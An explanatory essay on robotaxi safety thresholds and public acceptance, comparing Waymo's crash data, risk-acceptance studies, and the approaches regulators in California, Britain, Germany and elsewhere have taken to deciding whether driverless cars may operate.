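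Waymo's crash comparison misses some harms. Residents told California's regulator that the cars had blocked ambulances. The comparison includes a crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but not a patient who reaches hospital late because of one. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, even if somebody alleges that it contributed, because police data leave out such vehicles too. This keeps the comparison even.

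Animal deaths are missing as well. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that animals killed by the cars led to protests in San Francisco, where city supervisor Jackie Fielder asked state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether the cars could operate. A city could measure some of these harms, for instance by matching ambulance delays in its dispatch records with the positions of stopped robotaxis. It would still have to decide how many minutes of delay outweigh one injury avoided.

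An average can also hide a risk that falls on particular people, which the newsletter essay calls a risk hot spot. A fleet might prevent 50 deaths a year among car passengers but kill ten more wheelchair users than human drivers would. It would save 40 lives a year overall, but few people would call it acceptable. Waymo's figures show no such pattern for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, but the company doesn't break them down by age or disability.

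### How much risk people accept

Waymo says the comparison measures its cars' effect on safety, but it doesn't claim that its record proves them safe enough. It says it decides whether they are ready through a separate process, its safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains. Long before robotaxis existed, engineers in other industries faced the question of how much risk is unreasonable.

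Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed in 1969 that society had already answered the question of how safe is safe enough, because the risks people had long lived with were the ones they accepted. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he compared the deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as driving, flying and hunting with estimates of their monetary benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

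The first of these findings matters more for robotaxis, because a passenger chooses the ride but a cyclist in the next lane doesn't. Taken literally, Starr's ratio would require a robotaxi to be 1,000 times safer for the cyclist than for the passenger, which no company could achieve or demonstrate. Even with a much smaller ratio, a single threshold for all road users would be wrong.

A weakness of Starr's method is that people may live with a risk because they can't avoid it or don't know about it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly instead. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 76 people recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also said how much safer each should be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

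The participants thought most of the current risks were too high. If they described their own views accurately, Starr had mistaken toleration for acceptance. But the two studies agree in part, since participants would accept more risk from activities they thought more beneficial. How much risk they would accept also depended on how well people understood it and whether they chose it. Seventy-six members of one organisation can't represent a country, but the study shows why a count of deaths alone doesn't predict which risks people will put up with.

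### How much safer people say the cars must be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu gave 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk, from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Respondents did not have to say how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers for each kind of vehicle and compared the levels of risk that the same share of people would accept.

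Respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles as readily as human-driven ones only if the self-driving vehicles were four to five times as safe. About half hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

Whether Waymo's record meets the lower of these demands depends on the study. Waymo's own figures show 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes its cars between five and six times as safe as human drivers and meets the demand. The IIHS estimate of 68% fewer crashes makes them about three times as safe, which does not. Neither result is close to the higher demand of 100 times. The comparison is loose, because a crash rate only approximates the risk the respondents were asked to judge, but it shows how two sound studies of the same cars could lead a regulator to opposite decisions.

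In *How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan investigate the reasons behind such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm more than a person who performs equally well, and to most people's belief that they drive better than average.

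The second belief explains how someone can want a safer car for herself than she thinks is necessary for everyone. Suppose a driver believes that she crashes half as often as the average. She may well agree that a car that cuts the average crash rate by 40% would save many lives if everybody used it, but she would expect her own risk to rise. If most drivers reason this way, most will refuse a car that would make them safer as a group.

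Some of these drivers would be right. If people who are drunk, reckless or half asleep drove a tenth of all miles and had half of all crashes, everyone else's crash rate would be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56% of the average. A sober driver who wants a robotaxi to be nearly twice as safe as the average would only be asking that it be as safe as she is. The bias is that too many people count themselves among the best drivers. A threshold based on sober driving would meet the reasonable part of their demand.

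### Are these demands any better than other survey answers?

A person who says that a car must be five times safer is answering a hypothetical question, just as she is when she says whether she would ride in one, so her answer has the same weaknesses. It is also less reliable because few people have a feel for the difference between one death in 100 million miles and one in 500 million, and the way a researcher presents the risk may shape the answer.

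People's willingness to ride doesn't match their stated safety demands very well. In YouGov's American survey, over four times as many people wanted to ride in a driverless car, or already had, as thought one currently safer than a car with an average driver. If people insisted on a fivefold improvement before riding, most of that first group should have been unwilling. By contrast, no safety improvement would satisfy the people who told pollsters they would refuse even a completely safe robotaxi, so safety can't be their only objection.

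However, ridership cannot replace asking people what they accept, because bystanders bear the risk without buying a ride. Stated preferences may be the only evidence available for them.

If officials use survey answers as evidence of what people think they are owed, and not to forecast who will ride, the answers have to reflect views people would still hold after learning what the numbers mean. A single questionnaire is a bad way to find out whether they do. A public dialogue that gave people time to study real crash figures would be better.

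In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The inconsistency is real, but it could be resolved by asking either less of robotaxis or more of human drivers. Fischhoff's participants, who thought most existing risks were too high, would probably have preferred the second.

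### Several ways to be "safe enough"

In 2019 Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND which ways of showing that AVs are acceptably safe would persuade different groups. RAND's report, *Safe enough* (Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2020), sorts the approaches into three kinds.

| Approach | What counts as evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Crashes and injuries, or warning signs such as near misses | Serious crashes are too rare early on, and warning signs may not predict them |
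| Process | How the company designs, tests and reviews its system | Outsiders see little of it, and a good process can still produce a bad car |
| Threshold | A level of safety that the car must reach | Somebody has to choose the level |

In the project slides *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, Blumenthal calls measurement the gold standard "but elusive" and notes that developers know far more than anyone else. The three approaches work best together. Before launch, when the vehicles have driven hardly any miles, a regulator has to rely mostly on process. Later, crash measurements can confirm or contradict the predictions from the company's reviews. Neither process nor measurement can replace the threshold, because a measured rate can be judged acceptable only by comparison with something.

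Waymo's record shows how much the threshold decides. The gates below are all reasonable, and someone has proposed or implied each of them.

| Gate | IIHS estimate, to 2024 | Waymo's figures, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes than the average driver | Pass | Pass |
| At least four times as safe | Fail | Pass |
| 100 times as safe | Fail | Fail |
| No worse for cyclists | Unproven | Pass, on injuries |
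| Safer than a sober, attentive driver | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fewer fatal crashes, with 95% confidence | Unproven | Unproven |

More driving will eventually show whether the vehicles pass the gates marked "unproven", but no number of miles will show which gate is right. That depends on whether a pedestrian's risk should count for more than a passenger's, whether a new kind of death is worse than a familiar one, and how long a city should wait for certainty. The 95% confidence level is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would lower the requirement from 275 million death-free miles to 64 million. Requiring 99% would raise it to 422 million. RAND's researchers later modelled how many lives could be lost during such a wait, and that work is part of the case for a lower bar.

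These are judgements about how much risk some people may impose on others. Engineers have no special authority to make them, and neither do companies that gain from a low threshold. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argue in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that AVs have to prove themselves against the public's expectations, which come from experience with ordinary cars. If officials chose a threshold that most people thought far too lax, the cars could pass it and the public could still see them as an experiment on residents, which is how several San Franciscans described them to the regulator.

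A safety gate therefore can't be wholly independent of what the public will accept, but it depends on public opinion more narrowly than a poll on whether to allow the cars would. Opinion has no effect on how many cyclists a fleet injures, and a city could ask residents about the safety threshold once, before any company applied, rather than about each launch.

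## What have governments made deployment depend on?

On 10 August 2023, California's state regulators voted to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agencies and police union had objected. A GrowSF poll the following month found that a narrow majority of voters were also opposed. The regulators had read the objections, but their decision did not legally depend on them.

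### Two permits in California

A company that wants to run robotaxis in California needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put driverless cars on public roads, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to sell rides in them. The DMV must conclude that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury. The CPUC focuses on passengers, and its main requirement is a Passenger Safety Plan, in which the company explains how riders will find the right car, reach someone during the trip and get an answer to a complaint. The company must also let each passenger accept or decline a ride without a driver, but no rule requires it to get consent from other road users, such as cyclists.

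CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's application, lists 38 letters of support, two letters of concern and one protest, from three San Francisco agencies. The agencies wanted the state to set measures of readiness, keep the cars out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, and let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. CPUC staff ruled the protest improper because a protest can't reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on objections to policy. The Commission had declined to include performance targets when it wrote its rules in 2020, and staff only had to check that Waymo's application was complete and its safety plan reasonable.

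The CPUC did not require Waymo to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. When CPUC (2023) announced the vote, Commissioner John Reynolds said, "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers. San Francisco had submitted an analysis of an estimated 1.9 million miles, which suggested that Waymo's injury-crash rate was above the human average. The CPUC replied that so few miles couldn't support the comparison. That was a fair criticism, but the miles were also too few to show that the cars were safer.

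Opposition did slow the decision. According to Transport Topics, regulators postponed votes in June and July as resistance grew. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) reports that the final vote was 3–1 and that the city then asked the CPUC to suspend the approvals. Both companies could already carry passengers without a driver throughout the city, as long as the rides were free. The approvals let them charge fares, which gave them a commercial reason to add more driverless cars.

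The city's voters were almost evenly divided on the service, but the letters overwhelmingly supported it. Most of the letters came from organisations, including disability charities, chambers of commerce and technology lobby groups, so officials who judged public opinion by them would have overestimated support.

The CPUC told its critics to take their policy objections to its rulemaking, the separate process in which it revises the rules for every company. Few members of the public have done so. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a set of rule changes that a commissioner proposed in September 2026, drew three public comments, whereas Nordhoff analysed 328 from the 2023 decision. The low number is unsurprising, because the 2026 proposal covers dull subjects such as exemptions and paperwork. Still, residents tend to object when many more of the cars are about to arrive on their streets, and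 the regulator may have settled the rules years earlier.

### Why Cruise lost its permits

Within days of the vote, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV had no penalty milder than suspending or revoking a permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

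The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds: the cars were not safe for the public's operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, its acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk, and public safety required an immediate suspension. The misrepresentation, according to the Assembly committee, was that Cruise allegedly paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

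None of these grounds concerns public opinion. Under the CPUC's rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Waymo kept its permits because the grounds concerned only Cruise. The ground of misrepresentation also protects the rest of the system, because a regulator that relies on companies for crash reports can't judge safety once it has reason to doubt those reports.

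### What the objections changed

San Francisco's complaints didn't stop the 2023 approval, but many of them later became conditions on how the cars operate. The state legislature passed a law in 2024 in response to concerns from the city's public safety officials, and the DMV adopted broader rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the main changes.

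| Complaint or gap in 2023 | Rule from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cars interfered with emergency crews | Companies must order cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message |
| Nobody had to report cars stuck in traffic lanes | Companies must report each case, including whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle |
| The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit | It can limit fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather |
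| Police could not cite a car with no driver | Officers can issue the company a notice of noncompliance |
| No set steps from testing to deployment | Testing with a safety driver, then without one, for 50,000 miles at each stage |

The mileage rule looks like demonstrated safety, but it demonstrates very little. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles that were serious enough to report to the police. A fleet that crashed exactly as often would expect 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles, so its chance of finishing a stage without one would be:

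*e^(−0.203) ≈ 82%*

A fleet that crashed four times as often would still have a 44% chance. The rule ensures that companies test in stages, but evidence that the cars are safe enough has to come from elsewhere, mainly the safety case that the DMV now requires from every applicant.

The 2026 rules did not change the role of local consent. When Waymo applied to expand into more of California, including San Diego, the region's transit agency argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service operated there. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets the argument aside as a matter for rulemaking and approves the expansion. Waymo pointed out that the Commission had already refused to give cities a veto, which would have created a patchwork of local regulations.

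A robotaxi company needs an airport's permission before it can pick up passengers there, and the September proposal would require the company to send the CPUC that permission in writing. San Francisco owns the region's largest airport, so the city can keep robotaxis away from the terminals, but it can't keep them off its streets.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle for use without a human monitoring it only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers will judge this using a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety is better with them than without them.

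Opinion influenced the choice of standard but did not determine it. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft principles, sets out the history. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the minister. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, but the respondents were people and companies who had chosen to reply.

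The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops in three places, described in its *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Participants gave the careful and competent standard moderate support, and liked it more when they learned that it was higher than the average driver's. The consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The government kept the careful and competent standard because it was concerned that a higher one would delay deployment and any reduction in deaths, would depart from a planned international regulation, and had no agreed definition.

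Workshop participants had more influence on how the government will test the vehicles. They and most people who answered an earlier call for evidence described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting speed to the conditions. Most of the ten draft principles describe such behaviours. One also requires vehicles to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a group of road users, since a good average could hide harm to a minority.

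The British government considered a numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. It expects the first fleets to be too small to show whether they meet a target, and reliable local figures for human drivers are hard to find. Without a target, though, a car could handle every situation an examiner tests and still crash too often in situations that weren't tested. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring ministers to monitor authorised vehicles and publish a report on their performance each year.

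By late 2026 the full system was not yet working. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, reports that the government will put the principles before Parliament in 2027. In the meantime, ministers have opened a separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services, and it does include a local veto. If a service resembles a taxi, every taxi licensing authority in its area must consent, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). A service covering all of Greater Manchester, where ten boroughs license taxis separately, would need ten consents. A service in London would need one, from Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's transport under the elected mayor.

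Consent here means the agreement of a public body. TfL doesn't have to poll Londoners before giving it, though it can take account of local policies such as the mayor's transport strategy. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee complains that consent gives TfL only one chance to influence a permit, and notes that TfL has no say over tests on London's roads. The committee wants TfL to issue the permits itself. The Department for Transport (2026) told the committee that the current arrangement follows the Law Commissions' advice and the national structure that the Act created.

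No driverless passenger service had started in London under the scheme by the beginning of November. Uber and the British company Wayve held a launch party there in September, but Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that their cars need a human driver because they run under ordinary private-hire licences. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported on 1 November that licensed drivers were still on board. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay on infighting at TfL, technical trouble and a power struggle at City Hall. A survey of how comfortable Londoners are with driverless cars would not have predicted any of these obstacles.

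### Germany's balance of risks

Germany settled on a condition for licensing automated vehicles before it had any driverless service. In 2017 an ethics commission of 14 experts, appointed by the transport minister and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules for automated driving. Under one of them, the state may license such systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". If they meet this condition, some unavoidable risk is no reason to keep the vehicles off the road.

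The word "promise" matters because no company could have proved a lower death rate before deployment. The commission also put the protection of individuals ahead of calculations of overall benefit, and held that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. A fleet that saved passengers by endangering pedestrians would therefore be hard to defend under the commission's rules, even if it saved lives overall.

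The law parliament passed in 2021 allows driverless vehicles in defined areas and turns the principle into engineering requirements. A vehicle must obey traffic law, avoid collisions and stop safely when it can't continue, and a person must be able to supervise it remotely. Its collision-avoidance system must put human life first and may not weigh one person's life against another's by characteristics such as age. The law doesn't set a crash rate that the vehicle has to beat. A federal agency approves the vehicle, and the authorities in each state approve the area where it runs. Officials have to judge whether the vehicle and area meet the technical conditions, and a poll would not be grounds for approving or refusing them.

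### Where politicians were the gate

New York's 2026 robotaxi proposal failed without any regulator ruling on the cars. In January, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City if companies showed local support and high safety standards. She withdrew the plan in February, and her office said it lacked enough support to advance, including in the legislature. Unions representing transport workers and drivers had opposed it.

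The cars' crash record had not changed in those weeks. The outcome depended, as it does for any bill, on whether enough legislators would vote for it. Public feeling can influence them, but so can a well-organised union, a donor or a rival bill. Legislators also consider how strongly people feel, so a union whose members fear for their jobs may have more influence than a much larger number of residents who would quite like to try a robotaxi, even though a poll would count each person equally.

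In 2025, after Waymo had begun mapping Boston's streets, city councillors proposed an ordinance on automated vehicles. It would have required a human safety operator in every vehicle and a city study before commercial service could begin, with drivers' representatives among the advisers. The study would have delayed robotaxis, but the operator requirement would have ruled them out, since a robotaxi with a paid operator costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. Many survey respondents say they want an operator requirement.

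A city can impose such terms only if its state allows it. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so the Austin and Dallas city councils had no vote on whether Waymo could operate there.

Dubai's 2023 law on autonomous vehicles makes the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority responsible for licensing them, testing them and setting the conditions for operating them. The law doesn't require public acceptance, and Dubai has no elected legislature that could refuse deployment. The government had announced years earlier that it wanted a quarter of all journeys to be autonomous by 2030, which gave officials a reason to introduce the vehicles whether or not residents liked them. Dubai might well have met a public acceptance requirement, since opinion in the Emirates was among the most favourable that KPMG recorded.

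### How a town consents to nuclear waste

Outside transport, some governments make a project depend on local agreement. This approach is best developed for underground nuclear waste stores, because several countries tried to choose sites without asking local people and met fierce resistance.

| Place | How the community gave or refused consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki, Finland | Municipal council vote, 2000 | 20–7 in favour |
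| Östhammar, Sweden | Municipal council vote, 2020 | 38–11 in favour |
| Ignace, Canada | Residents' vote, then a council decision, 2024 | 77% of voters in favour |
| Theddlethorpe, England | County council decision, 2025 | Withdrew |

In Sweden and Finland, the law gives the municipality a veto over a proposed nuclear waste store. Swedish engineers began investigating the rock near Östhammar in 2002, so residents had 18 years to question them before the council voted to approve the store. The national radiation safety authority and a court reviewed the store's safety separately from that vote, and the government made the final decision. A council veto or a finding that the store was unsafe could have stopped the project.

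In Canada, the site needed the consent of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation as well as Ignace, because it lies in the Nation's territory. The Nation's members voted separately in November 2024 to let detailed study of the site go ahead. Their agreement was conditional, and the Nation kept its own process for assessing the project.

England's 2018 policy for finding a nuclear waste disposal site relies on a right to withdraw. A community joins the search voluntarily and receives up to £1 million a year for local projects while it takes part, and more if deep drilling begins. The main local councils can pull out any time before the final test of public support. Lincolnshire County Council did so in June 2025, after the developer shifted its focus from a disused gas terminal to open farmland. One could object that the payments buy agreement from places that need the money, although Lincolnshire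 withdrew despite them.

Consent of this kind differs from a survey answer. The people of Östhammar were deciding about one store in one place, while someone who tells a pollster that she would feel uneasy in a driverless car may be picturing any vehicle on any road. The council's vote had consequences, so its members had a reason to find out what they were agreeing to and had to answer to their neighbours for it. A poll respondent isn't responsible for the result and can't withdraw her answer when the plans change. A council can also bargain, as the Atlanta drivers and the participants in the British dialogue wanted to.

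The method wouldn't be easy to apply to robotaxis, which have no fixed neighbours, but it would work better in one respect, because consent would be easier to withdraw. The English right to withdraw expires because nobody can sensibly withdraw consent to a store once it is full of waste. A city that changed its mind about robotaxis could have them off the road within days, so it could agree to a trial year without committing itself permanently.

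None of the authorities described here has made deployment legally conditional on a measured acceptance score. England's waste policy comes closest, because its final test of public support can be a referendum, a formal consultation or a poll of a representative sample. But it is a policy rather than a statute, it covers underground waste disposal rather than autonomous systems, and no community has yet reached the test.

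## Should legitimacy rest on acceptance or on demonstrated safety?

California's utilities commission let robotaxi companies charge fares in San Francisco when just over half the city's voters opposed the service. Östhammar's councillors approved a nuclear waste store after residents had spent 18 years questioning the engineers. Both decisions were lawful, but many people would say only Östhammar's was fully legitimate. Whether they are right depends on what legitimacy requires.

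### What a poll can show

In the sociologist Max Weber's influential account, a government is legitimate in the sociological sense if the people it rules have faith in its authority, whether because of tradition, a charismatic leader or trust in the law (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). A town might have that faith in a council that had secretly rigged its own election, but the council would still lack legitimacy in the normative sense.

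Opinion research can directly measure legitimacy in Weber's sense, which is about faith in an authority, but most AV surveys ask how comfortable people are with the cars. A San Franciscan might dread robotaxis and still think the state had every right to approve them, while her neighbour might enjoy the rides and think the companies had bought the decision. To measure legitimacy, a pollster would have to ask whether the right body had decided, and whether it had decided fairly. The British survey question about confidence in national governments to regulate the vehicles comes closer to this than any question about comfort.

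Even a good survey question would leave doubts about whether the answers measure legitimacy. In *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, the political scientist Scharpf (2007) argues that the function of legitimacy is to get people to comply voluntarily with decisions they don't welcome. He is wary of survey data because people's professed beliefs are only loosely tied to their behaviour, and he treats falling turnout or violent protest as better indicators. For robotaxis, the equivalent would be the number of residents who obstruct the cars, though a few people with traffic cones can cause many obstructions.

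A poll's relevance to normative legitimacy depends on what makes power rightful. John Locke thought that nobody could come under another's political power without consenting to it. A favourable poll isn't consent in his sense, because even the respondents who said yes haven't agreed to anything.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. Residents already have reason to avoid being run over, and a regulator with the crash data can judge better than they can which fleet is more likely to hit them. By Raz's test, the regulator could have authority on that question even if most residents distrusted it. It has no such advantage in judging whether reducing injuries is worth the loss of taxi jobs.

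The political theorist David Beetham thought power was legitimate when it could be justified in terms of the beliefs of those subject to it, which is different from their believing that it is legitimate. On this view, surveys can help identify the beliefs a justification has to address. If residents object mainly that companies experimented on them without asking, a low crash rate doesn't answer the objection.

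### Participation and results

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws a distinction close to the choice between the two gates. Using terms from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, he argues that government *by* the people is legitimate because its decisions come from the people's own preferences (input-oriented legitimacy), while government *for* the people is legitimate because its decisions serve their common interest (output-oriented legitimacy).

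An acceptance gate rests on participation and a safety gate on results, but neither meets all of Scharpf's conditions for legitimacy. He argues that majority rule can bind a minority only if the majority's preferences take the minority's welfare into account. A city where most people drive could vote for a fleet that was safe around cars but dangerous to cyclists, and the vote alone wouldn't give cyclists a reason to accept it. His standard for results includes protection from abuse by the majority, through rights and independent courts, as well as effective solutions to shared problems, so an average crash rate measures only part of it.

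Scharpf later gave results priority, arguing in a German essay that government power is justified in the first place by the need to solve problems that individuals, voluntary cooperation and markets can't. Dangerous roads are an example. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, relay his point that all advanced democracies delegate some decisions, including those on central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration. A vehicle regulator could likewise approve vehicles without polling the public each time, provided that elected legislators had set its task and could change it.

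### The case for an acceptance gate

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Waymo's test cars and throwing rocks at them. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that such people are wronged even if no car ever hits them, because the company can decide at its own discretion how much danger they live with, and they can't avoid, resist or contest the decision.

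Maheshwari and Nyholm call this relationship domination, an idea from republican political theory. The standard example is an enslaved person with a kind master, who remains unfree because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, an excellent crash record is like the master's kindness because it makes the situation much less dangerous without giving the family any power over it.

This is a good argument for giving residents some control, but a poll is neither the only way nor the best way to do that. A regulator that can stop the cars, a court that hears complaints and a council that must face voters can all check the company's power. A favourable poll might even leave the Chandler couple worse off, because the company could cite a result that they couldn't withdraw.

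Another argument is that safety is only one of the ways these systems affect people. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* points out that technologies create winners and losers. Cities may have to rebuild roads at public expense to suit cars that mainly benefit people who are already well off, and crash rates don't show who should pay for that work. In 2015, for example, a Volvo prototype lost track of the lane markings during a demonstration for the mayor of Los Angeles, and the executive showing it joked that the city needed to paint its roads.

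In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that risk analysts tend to count what they can measure, such as deaths and money, and leave out harms such as social isolation. He thinks experts should set out the facts and options and leave the decision to politicians, who can weigh all the considerations and negotiate compromises. His argument supports making these decisions through politics more than it supports making them by opinion poll.

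The public could also have a say in how the cars drive. Reed Mobility (2023) describes a proposal that the goals built into driving software should have "democratic legitimacy", with input from the communities affected. Residents might, for example, help decide how much room a car should leave when it passes a cyclist. That would require asking people much more specific questions than whether they feel comfortable with driverless cars.

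The most practical argument for basing legitimacy on acceptance is that a backlash can end a safe programme. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that strong opinions on both sides could cause severe social conflict, and that low tolerance for accidents could delay systems that would reduce their number. Officials who fear a backlash have good reason to find out who is angry and why, but giving opponents a veto to avoid one would reward whoever threatened the most trouble. Comfort polls would also predict a backlash poorly, since most people who would feel uneasy in a driverless car never obstruct one.

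### The case for a safety gate

A cyclist's chance of being hit by a robotaxi is the same whether 20% or 80% of her neighbours approve of robotaxis. If a city chose between two companies by popularity, it could easily pick the one that would injure more people. Public opinion also changes for reasons unrelated to the company applying to deploy, as when one Uber crash reduced trust in every company's cars.

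Companies can also influence public opinion directly. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* draws on the historian Peter Norton's account of how the American car industry did this in the 1920s. Industry groups taught children the new rules of the road, and people who crossed streets as they always had came to be called "jaywalkers". By the 1930s most people took it for granted that streets belonged mainly to cars. A company can argue over how to count crashes, as the dispute over human benchmarks shows, but advertising can't change whether someone was injured.

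Delaying deployment can also lead to more deaths. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and her colleague David Groves estimated how many by comparing a policy of letting people buy automated cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the difference with two of the 500 futures they modelled.

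| | Release at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting 20 years leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the futures, and waiting never saved more in the long term.

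The estimate depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that software gets safer mainly by driving many miles, and they called rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible. Waymo has since come close to doing that. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, yet all of its driverless miles are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. The comparison is loose, because Waymo keeps to areas it has mapped, while Kalra and Groves modelled cars for consumers. Still, Waymo's record weakens the case for selling cars that are barely better than human drivers, and also the case for keeping out cars that are already much better.

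RAND's total also can't be applied to a single city that delays a robotaxi permit. Waymo's whole fleet drives 4 million miles a week. If its safety record holds and every mile replaces one driven by an average human, the fleet prevents about 42 crashes a year that would kill or seriously injure someone. That is a strong reason to avoid needless delay, but the number is far below 26,000 deaths.

Kalra accepts that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and she suggests a threshold somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The two scenarios allow a rough check. If early release carried some chance of a backlash that wiped out all the savings, and late release carried none, the two policies would save equal numbers of lives when:

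*1.1 million × (1 − chance of backlash) = 580,000*

The chance of a backlash would have to be about 47%, so fear of one justifies a long delay only if the backlash is that likely and also permanent. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says this did not influence the research.

### Opinion that forms after the cars arrive

One objection to requiring public acceptance before deployment is that it is circular. In San Francisco, a majority came to favour driverless cars only after they were on the streets. If a city requires majority support before the first car arrives, residents never get the experience that might have produced that majority.

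Denver's residents could read about San Francisco before forming a view, so a defender of the gate could argue that people can learn from other cities. That requires some city to go first without a majority, and its bystanders then bear a risk for everyone else's benefit.

Later approval has its own weakness, because people can get used to serious harm. US road deaths averaged more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s, and individual deaths had stopped being news. A poll on whether to allow cars would surely have found overwhelming support, but that support would not have shown that the deaths were justified. Some of San Francisco's new supporters may have learned that the driverless cars drive well, while others may have stopped noticing them.

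Researchers could test whether approval reflects the cars' safety record or just habit. They could give half of a survey sample accurate local crash figures and the other half figures from a fleet with a worse record, then tell everyone the truth afterwards. If approval was just as high among people who saw the worse record, it would be a sign of habit, not evidence that the cars were safe enough.

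Requiring demonstrated safety before deployment is circular too. A company needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and it can't drive those miles among the public without permission to start. Staged deployment is the best way to address this problem for both safety and acceptance requirements, because each stage exposes a limited number of people and produces evidence for the next decision.

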